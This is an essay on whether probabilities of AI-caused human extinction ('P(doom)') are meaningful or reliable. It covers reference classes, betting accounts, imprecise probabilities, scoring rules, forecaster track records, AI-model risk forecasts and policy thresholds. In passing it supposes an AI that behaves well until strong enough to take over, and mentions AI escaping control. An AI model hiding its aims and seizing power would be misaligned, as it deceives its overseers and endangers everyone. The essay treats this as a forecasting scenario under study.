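A forecaster with a good theory can estimate a probability without close precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who states exact odds of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts, one after another, for a hidden jewel. They think asteroid impacts are the only existential risk that can be estimated this way.

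Impacts that release more energy are rarer, and the relationship is regular enough that scientists can extend it from the small impacts they have observed to larger ones they haven't. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that an impact of at least one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) happens once a year, that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts six times rarer, and that it takes 100 million kilotons to cause a global catastrophe. That is eight tenfold increases from one kiloton, so a catastrophic impact would happen once every 6⁸ years, or about 1.7 million years. The chance of one in the next century would be about 0.006%.

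To set the threshold, researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and make agriculture collapse worldwide. This is still some way short of extinction, so anyone who wants the probability that everyone dies has to judge how many people would find something to eat.

The result is not exact. If impacts become only five times rarer at each step, the chance per century rises from 0.006% to about 0.026%. But scientists know that more observations of impacts would settle the disagreement, because each one gives evidence about the same physical process that would cause the large impact they worry about.

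Nothing comparable exists for AI. One could treat incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face as the equivalent of small asteroid impacts, but nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for each permanent loss of control, or whether break-ins would lead to one at all. Researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the physics of asteroids. Even if the calculation were right, it would help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

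A commenter on the essay raised another difficulty. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids without considering human action, because people don't cause asteroids, and then estimate separately how much deflecting one would help. With AI, there is no risk to estimate until people act. The companies that build it also try to make it controllable, because customers want products that do what they're told. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of this effort to assume, without a physical law to base the decision on.

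### Judgement without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that only a guess remains. They argue that calling it a subjective probability spares the forecaster from explaining how she used evidence or theory, but doesn't remove the need for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes existential risk from AI seriously, similarly concedes that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom), and that each person judges for themselves how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will cope.

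Unsurprisingly, the results vary a great deal. In the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. That is at least a hundred times the figure that separates the lowest quarter of superforecasters from the rest. These people had spent months trying to persuade each other. (Whether a forecaster's good record on other questions should count in her favour is a separate issue.)

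All of this is about how reliable the numbers are. Calling them meaningless requires a view about what any probability means, and philosophers have argued about that since long before AI existed.

### The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics could be correct, but they would lead to opposite advice for John Smith, who is English and has consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class. He recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with consumption. But if only four of them have ever gone to Madeira, that class is too small to rely on, and Smith's doctor has to choose between a relevant class and a well-documented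 one.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects all the main theories of probability, although many philosophers thought it affected only the one that defines probability as a frequency. If a probability is a share of equally likely possibilities, someone has to decide how to divide them up. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, someone has to decide how to describe the evidence. If it is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, someone has to decide what the set-up includes.

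A theory that treats probability as just a person's degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that such a theory leaves it unclear why we should let probabilities guide what we do. He proposes that every probability is conditional. John Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and another given only that he is 50, and neither is the true probability. This removes the question of which number is correct in itself, but Hájek concedes that Smith still needs to know which condition to use when he makes his plans.

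On this view, AI extinction isn't a special case. A P(doom) of 10% depends on what the speaker takes into account, but so does the insurer's 4%. If this dependence made a number meaningless, the insurer's 4% would be meaningless too.

Philosophers still disagree about probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that the reference class problem "is actually a problem". In his account, every probability comes from a prediction method that turns a few chosen features of a situation into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably treated her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors could have used other features. They should choose features based on which group of patients they want their predictions to be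 accurate for.

Höltgen judges predictions by calibration, which means that the sum of the predictions equals the number of events that happen. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 60% chance each, 60 of them should occur, and it doesn't matter to an insurer which ones. But extinction is a single event. Someone who gives it 10% has predicted a tenth of an event, and either none or one will happen, so by itself the prediction cannot be calibrated. Höltgen says calibration is too much to hope for when we have only a few predictions about particularly grave events. His account of Knightian uncertainty also describes the complaint made by Hassabis and by Narayanan and Kapoor. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the kind in which people cannot calculate the odds, and Höltgen takes it to mean only that nobody has a prediction method they trust.

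### Belief as a willingness to bet

The woman on the train could be 90% sure of her front door without any past cases, because the number described how she would choose. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in terms of bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If that price is ten cents, her probability is 10%.

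Her prices still have to be consistent. Suppose she would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She would then spend $1.10 on the pair, collect $1, and lose ten cents whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person can avoid such certain losses only by following the laws of probability.

A researcher's choice between two dangers can show roughly how likely she thinks AI extinction is. A bet can't, because nobody would be around to collect. Imagine a machine that will draw one ball from a bag of 1,000 at the end of the century and kill everyone if the ball is red. The researcher may switch off either this machine or all danger of extinction from AI this century, but not both. If she would switch off the AI danger when one ball is red, and the machine when 200 are, her probability of AI extinction this century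 is between 0.1% and 20%. Someone who claims that the question is meaningless would have no reason to prefer one switch to the other in either case, and it's hard to believe that many people would feel that way.

Gowers gives a less artificial example. He describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on extinction by AI. He doesn't believe there is a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, but he knows roughly what that belief would commit him to. He writes that if he came to hold it, he doubts he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

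The betting account therefore gives P(doom) a meaning, but it does little to justify any particular value. A person who says 0.001% and a person who says 60% can both be consistent. Ramsey knew that the account was idealised, because people dislike risk and care less about an extra dollar the more they have. He compared the psychological theory behind it to Newton's mechanics, which is useful even though it is false.

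Experts who refuse to give a number can cite John Maynard Keynes. In 1937 he wrote that some matters are uncertain in a deeper sense than a game of roulette, such as the price of copper in twenty years' time or when a new invention will become obsolete, and that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about them. His description seems to fit AI too, but he was denying that anyone could calculate a probability, not that people can have more or less reasonable expectations. In his earlier work he had held that we can sometimes judge one thing more probable than another without being able to put a number on either. He also observed that we have to act anyway, and that we then tend to behave as if we had done the calculation.

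### Would words be any better?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this objection would also rule out judgments that nobody would call meaningless. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* describes an imaginary team of experts who study whether people will land on Mars by 2050 and conclude, without a formal model, that it's "very unlikely". The same phrase also applies to reaching Pluto by then, and to reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overthrowing known physics. To distinguish these cases, one could invent more phrases or use percentages. If somebody still insists that such numbers are not really probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and keep using them in the same way.

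He grants that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about Mars, which are in turn more lightly held than a weather forecast. But he denies that a number has to show how much the person giving it knows. A coin you know is fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased, if you have no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the 50% can ask.

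Alexander is less convincing when he claims that a person with no knowledge at all should put the chance of AI destroying the world at 50%. That figure depends on dividing the future into two possibilities. If the person divides it into three, in which AI destroys the world, something else does, or nothing does, the same reasoning gives a third. Alexander doesn't rely much on the 50%, since he goes on to say that we do know some things. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, so the probability should start low, but AI seems more likely to do it than a new way of cracking walnuts. This is sensible but vague enough to fit both 0.1% and 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle, which is a further sign that they don't think the numbers are meaningless.

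Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered their essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that nuclear war lacks a clear reference class too, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, with some close calls since. James Acton, who wrote about the subject for Metaculus, compared forecasting their use to predicting the 2024 American election using only the results of elections before 1804. He still thinks such forecasting is worth trying, because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the risk.

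Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, news readers were told that Russia "probably" wouldn't invade, that an invasion was a "distinct possibility", and that it would not happen. Metaculus's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. The numbers were easier to compare than the words, and they moved in the right direction. But the example gives her case only limited support, because by February forecasters could follow the build-up of Russian troops and knew of other invasions that began that way. It isn't clear what the equivalent evidence would be for AI extinction.

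She also imagines two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk at about one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, an event to which this person gives a 1% chance. These numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already makes one in 100,000:

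0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is ten times the person's starting estimate of one in a million, before counting any way to go extinct without the attack. It's only a slip in an illustration, but it helps Hickman's side of the argument more than a correct example would have, because meaningless numbers couldn't contradict one another. Nobody could have found the mistake if the same person had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and would become "somewhat less unlikely" after an attack.

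### Giving a range instead

A researcher who finds 10% too precise but "I don't know" too uninformative can use imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that this approach represents a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have an exact estimate. If their estimates of the risk of AI extinction range from 1% to 50%, the person believes only what all the members agree on, such as that the risk is at least 1%.

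Giving a range lets people express how much evidence they have, which Alexander leaves for a follow-up question. Keynes called this the weight of the evidence and distinguished it from how far the evidence favours a claim. Someone who has tossed a coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads can say exactly 50%, while someone who knows nothing about the coin can say anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Whether the odds are known affects what people choose. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. Their preference for known odds makes sense if they give blue a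 range of probabilities, from 0 to two-thirds. Someone could likewise be willing to rely on a figure of 0.01% for asteroids but not on the same figure for AI.

Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the weight of evidence behind a number shows in how much the number moves when new evidence arrives. After a hundred coin tosses, one more head hardly changes the estimated chance of heads. On this account, Marcus's estimate had little evidence behind it, since one company's behaviour in one summer could more than triple it.

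Ranges have problems too, and the most serious here is that a range can be too wide to change with new evidence. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The committee member at 1% moves to about 3%, and the one at 50% moves to 75%, so the range shifts upwards, as it should. But if the range runs from 0 to 100%, the members at the two ends never move and the others still fill the space between them, so the range stays the same. A person who expresses complete ignorance about AI extinction this way would learn nothing from any number of disasters or successes, because she has to rule out part of the range at the start to learn from evidence.

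A range can also widen in response to information that looks irrelevant. Suppose you know nothing about a statement, so your range for its probability is 0 to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. She covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and the statement lands face up. Before the toss, you were 50% sure of heads. Now you know the coin shows heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your range for heads is also 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Philosophers call this dilation, and they disagree about whether it is a defect or just an unfamiliar consequence of knowing so little about the statement.

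In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against using ranges of probabilities because of the decisions they allow. He offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anybody who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose someone's probability of rain is 10% to 80%. Bet A gains $12.50 on average at 10% but loses $5 on average at 80%, so she may reasonably turn it down. The same goes for Bet B. She can therefore refuse both bets and miss a certain gain of $5, which Elga considers absurd.

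She could avoid this by always betting on the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that she would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, so she would be back to using the kind of precise probability she was trying to avoid. His argument is less decisive than it first appeared. Other philosophers found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this rule gives odd advice in other cases. Even if no rule worked well, that might only mean that people with poor evidence sometimes have no clearly best choice.

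### Which claim the missing cases support

P(doom) can be meaningful without comparable past events, because it can still guide choices and contradict a person's other beliefs. But a number can be nearly meaningless if nobody knows which outcome or period it refers to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, finds a single extinction probability informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Better wording can fix this vagueness, though not the lack of past cases.

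Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the numbers are meaningful but unreliable has much better support. The estimates from Freitas-Groff's classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand, we have nothing like the asteroid calculation to choose between them, and people still disagree widely after hearing one another's arguments. The numbers could become more reliable if someone found a theory of how AI systems escape control, or a pattern of smaller failures that reliably precede large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible in principle, but they don't expect it.

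Giving a wide range instead of a single number only partly solves the problem. A person who says "between 0.1% and 30%" needs less evidence than one who says "10%", but the ends of the range need support too. Evidence too weak to settle on one number is also too weak to show exactly where the reasonable numbers stop, such as at 0.1% rather than 0.01%. A range from 0 to 100% would avoid that difficulty, but anyone who held it would be unable to learn from new evidence.

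This gives someone like Hassabis a good reason to refuse to give a single figure. It does less to support his claim that the risk is "probably non-negligible", because that is a judgement about where the range begins, and he would need some evidence for that too.

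## Could a forecaster's track record justify the number instead?

People often accept a judgement they can't check because the person making it has usually been right. A patient may trust a doctor who has identified hundreds of rashes correctly, even if she can't explain how she does it. A forecaster with no past extinctions or proven theory to support her number could ask for the same trust, because anyone can check how her earlier forecasts turned out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a track record can justify trust in geopolitical forecasts, but argue that it can't for AI extinction. They say that skill at other questions may not carry over, that nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and that scores barely penalize forecasters who habitually overestimate the chance of rare disasters.

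A track record is usually an average of scores, and two scoring rules are especially common. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so she gets ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so she gets 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Under both rules, scores closer to zero are better, and she does best on average by reporting the probability she believes.

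It takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters. That project needed nine months to do it.

### Does skill carry over?

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't persuade anyone, because alien landings are nothing like elections. They think AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on, so the reference class problem applies to a forecaster's record as well as to the event.

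Forecasting skill can fail to carry over even between much closer subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and company revenue to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. He was mostly wrong to expect a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. His 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, written with a team, is roughly on track technically, but in it China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. This is only one forecaster's work, but it has been more accurate about technology than about society and politics, and the chance of extinction depends partly on how governments and companies respond to the danger.

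Scoring forecasts of extinction itself would give little evidence about who forecasts better. If humanity is still here in September 2036, Hubinger's 10% will have a logarithmic score of −0.105, and a forecast of 0.01% will have a score of −0.0001. That is the same gap as between forecasts of 70% and 63% for rain on a day when it rained. The comparison would also always favor the lower forecast, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores if humanity went extinct.

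### Why scores miss exaggerated tail risks

A tail risk has a very small probability and very large consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can overestimate such risks badly for years without harming her record, and they give the example of two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would they each have to make for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher?

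Suppose F says 0.5% and G says 1% on each of 200 questions with a true probability of 0.5%. On average, 199 of the events don't happen, and F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.005 on each, for a total of 1.00. One event does happen, and G's score on it is better by ln(0.01/0.005) = 0.69. F finishes only 0.31 ahead, and one more event would erase that lead.

Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. Averaged over true probabilities from 0 to ε, F leads by about ε/4 per question on the logarithmic score and ε²/3 on the Brier score. But only a fraction ε of all the questions fall in that range, and on the rest F and G give identical answers. Over the whole set, F's average lead is therefore

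logarithmic: ε × ε/4 = ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier: ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3 = 0.00000033

F also has to overcome luck. If scores on single questions have variance σ², a forecaster's average over *N* questions typically differs from its expected value by √(σ²/*N*). F's lead exceeds that difference only if *N* is larger than σ² divided by the lead squared. Narayanan and Kapoor put σ² at about 0.1 and then keep only the powers of ε. They get 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts, with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score.

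Those figures depend on an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that F and G answer *different* questions. Most of the luck then comes from who happens to get the easier questions. Tournaments usually give everybody the same ones, and this makes an enormous difference. The following calculation is new and does not come from the essay. A 95% chance of F finishing ahead requires roughly

*N* = 1.645² × *V* / lead²

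where *V* is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve.

With different questions, *V* is 2σ². The exact σ² is 1/4 for the logarithmic score, which gives about 2.2 billion forecasts, and 7/180 for the Brier score, which gives about 1.9 trillion. So the essay's first figure is, if anything, too low under the essay's own assumptions.

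With the same questions, the difference is zero whenever the true probability is at least 1%. *V* shrinks to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. Hence

logarithmic: *N* = 2.71 × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

Brier: *N* = 2.71 × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

F and G agree on 99% of these questions, so an organiser could leave those out and ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%. That would divide both totals by 100.

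| Questions F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones, keeping only powers of ε (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different ones, full calculation | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same ones | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same ones, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row is approximate because only about five events would happen in 1,000 such questions, and a bell curve doesn't describe counts that small very well.

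G's exaggeration is also mild, typically 1% instead of 0.5%. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million is much easier to catch. If 1% were right for each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none happen would be evidence that the forecasts were too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling systematic overestimates of tail risks "empirically undetectable". A few hundred well-chosen questions could detect them, although ordinary track records won't. It would still be hard to find hundreds of unlikely events that are independent of one another and have clear deadlines. The more serious doubt seems to be whether skill carries over, since a forecaster who proved reliable about dam failures and volcanic eruptions might still be bad at forecasting AI.

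Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the logarithmic score encourages high forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. The penalties for less extreme mistakes are lopsided too. Saying one in a million when the truth is 1% lowers the score by about 0.08 per question on average, while saying 1% when the truth is one in a million lowers it by about 0.01. The Brier score penalizes both mistakes equally. They infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range.

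That isn't quite right. If she thinks 1% and one in a million are equally plausible, she does best under either rule by reporting the average, about 0.5%, as their own footnote on averages implies. This can look like exaggeration because it is 5,000 times the low figure, but it is her actual probability that the event will happen.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Instead of waiting for an outcome, one can reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for questions that nobody can ever resolve. The idea is that if everybody is working hard to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess about the others' answers is her own best guess about the truth.

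They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to a conventional score based on real outcomes, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under conventional scoring, but cautions that the experiment's set-up differed somewhat from reciprocal scoring proper. The experimenters' second study had no observable outcome, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not its accuracy.

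Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method can work where effort brings people closer to the truth. They doubt this holds for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions and then published the median forecasts. Anyone who enters a similar contest now can score well by staying near those medians, even if the medians are wrong, because reciprocal scoring doesn't penalise a mistake that everybody shares.

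Supporters such as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more modest case for the method. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that, given how many lives are at stake, better forecasts would be worth having even if they improved only one to five years ahead. This is a reason to try the method, but an accurate forecast for 2028 would reassure few people if the danger comes in 2045.

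### Forecasting smaller disasters

A different approach is to ask about harms that people would survive and could count. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026 (Harford calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook). AI models make its forecasts every week. The institute takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities, allowing one per model family, and reports the median of their answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The models do their own web research and submit each probability with a short rationale and their main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

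The headline question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. On 10 September, the models' forecast was a 0.01% chance within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford reported under 5% for 2050, perhaps because he looked at a different weekly run. The models' forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 8.5% by 2050, so AI accounts for most of the risk in their forecasts.

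Human experts gave lower figures than the models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on a panel that answered a similar question put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' figure for 2050 is three times as high, and neither group has a track record on catastrophes that would help us choose between their forecasts.

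The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their general record. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from an organisation of superforecasters, objects that the comparison used old human forecasts and left out the team discussions that make superforecasters more accurate. A separate contest supports rough parity. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.935).

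But AIRO's questions differ from most of those, because an event that a model gives a 0.01% chance each year should happen only about once in 10,000 yearly forecasts. The institute therefore also asks about smaller harms from AI-related cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned systems, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Harford thinks we may well learn something about the larger risks from these smaller losses. They could show whether a forecaster expects far too many disasters or far too few.

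It is less clear how they would help with extinction. Someone who expects AI to do increasing damage before it kills everyone should expect many smaller disasters first, while someone who fears an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over should expect few. A decade without such disasters would count against the first person's forecast but barely against the second's. The thresholds can also be met by financial losses instead of deaths, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could count as a major harm.

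AIRO also includes estimates of how the risk changes if AI improves faster than expected. Assuming fast progress over the next six months multiplies the models' estimate for 2030 by 1.42. This result calls for some caution, because Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

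### How past forecasts about AI turned out

The 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 tournament also answered short-term questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models.

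| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the rows together implies that the experts gave this combination of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This ratio overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

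The experts may also have been right about AI simply because they expect all technology to advance quickly. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved weight, the forecasting specialists' did, because specialists in a subject tend to forecast worse. These results give little support to that preference, least of all on AI.

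In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews more recent forecasts, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematics question with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress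 in mathematics in 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and other reviews are more favorable. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the other tests, though they were 20 percentage points too low on one that measures hacking skill. An earlier analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic growth yet.

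So forecasts haven't always underestimated the pace of change, but they have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

A record of underestimating AI bears on extinction because any estimate of that risk depends partly on how likely somebody is to build superhuman AI. People who keep underestimating AI have probably set that probability too low, at least for the near future. The superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 was a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that it came from a 40% chance of superhuman AI and a 0.95% chance that such AI kills everyone. Making superhuman AI certain raises the total only to 0.95%, still less than a third of the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement has to be about what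 happens once superhuman AI exists. Its earlier arrival might also make it more dangerous, by leaving less time to prepare, but a record of predicting test scores can't show by how much.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people in the tournament had done on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. But with only 38 questions, and participant groups so similar in accuracy, a modest link would have been easy to miss. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will gain a good deal of credibility on how fast AI advances, but people could still disagree as much as ever about whether it will cause human extinction.

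## Can someone refuse to give a number and still take a position on policy?

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI long before anyone can check a forecast of extinction, and leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision. This is a problem for people who refuse to estimate the risk, because anyone who supports or opposes a costly rule seems to be acting as if the probability of extinction were above or below some threshold.

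Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × 0.1 × 1,000 units, so it is worth having if

*p* > cost / 100

If the rule does 1 unit of harm, it is worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 1%. If it does 0.005 units of harm, it is worth adopting if the risk exceeds 0.005%. If the 1,000 units stand for the deaths of all eight billion people alive today, a rule that does 1 unit of harm is as bad as eight million deaths.

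Someone with an imprecise probability might put the risk between 0.01% and 10%. She can support the rule at 0.005 units, because even the bottom of her range is above the 0.005% threshold. At 1 unit she is undecided, because the 1% threshold falls inside her range. If her range ran from 0 to 100%, she would be undecided at anything up to 100 units.

A person can decline to give a single number and still have views on policy. Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, he told Fridman that he had no P(doom).

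It is harder to work out what someone believes about extinction from the rules they oppose, because the level of risk at which they should support a rule also depends on how well they think it would work. A critic who thinks a rule would remove only a hundredth of the risk should oppose it at 1 unit unless she thinks the risk exceeds 10%. If she thinks the rule would increase the risk, she should oppose it however likely extinction is.

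### From "we can't know" to "it will be fine"

In a 2023 essay for his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen defended a policy while denying that anybody could predict its results. The Free Press republished the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI, including the people who predict extinction. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

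Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but our uncertainty would not be a good reason to relax.

It doesn't save the argument to list a hundred things the aliens could do, such as studying us, converting us to their religion or buying uranium for their reactor, and give each a 1% chance. Killing everyone would then be only 1% likely, but a longer list would lower that figure without making anyone safer. Others assume that a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies showing that the new coronavirus could spread between people, and told everyone not to worry.

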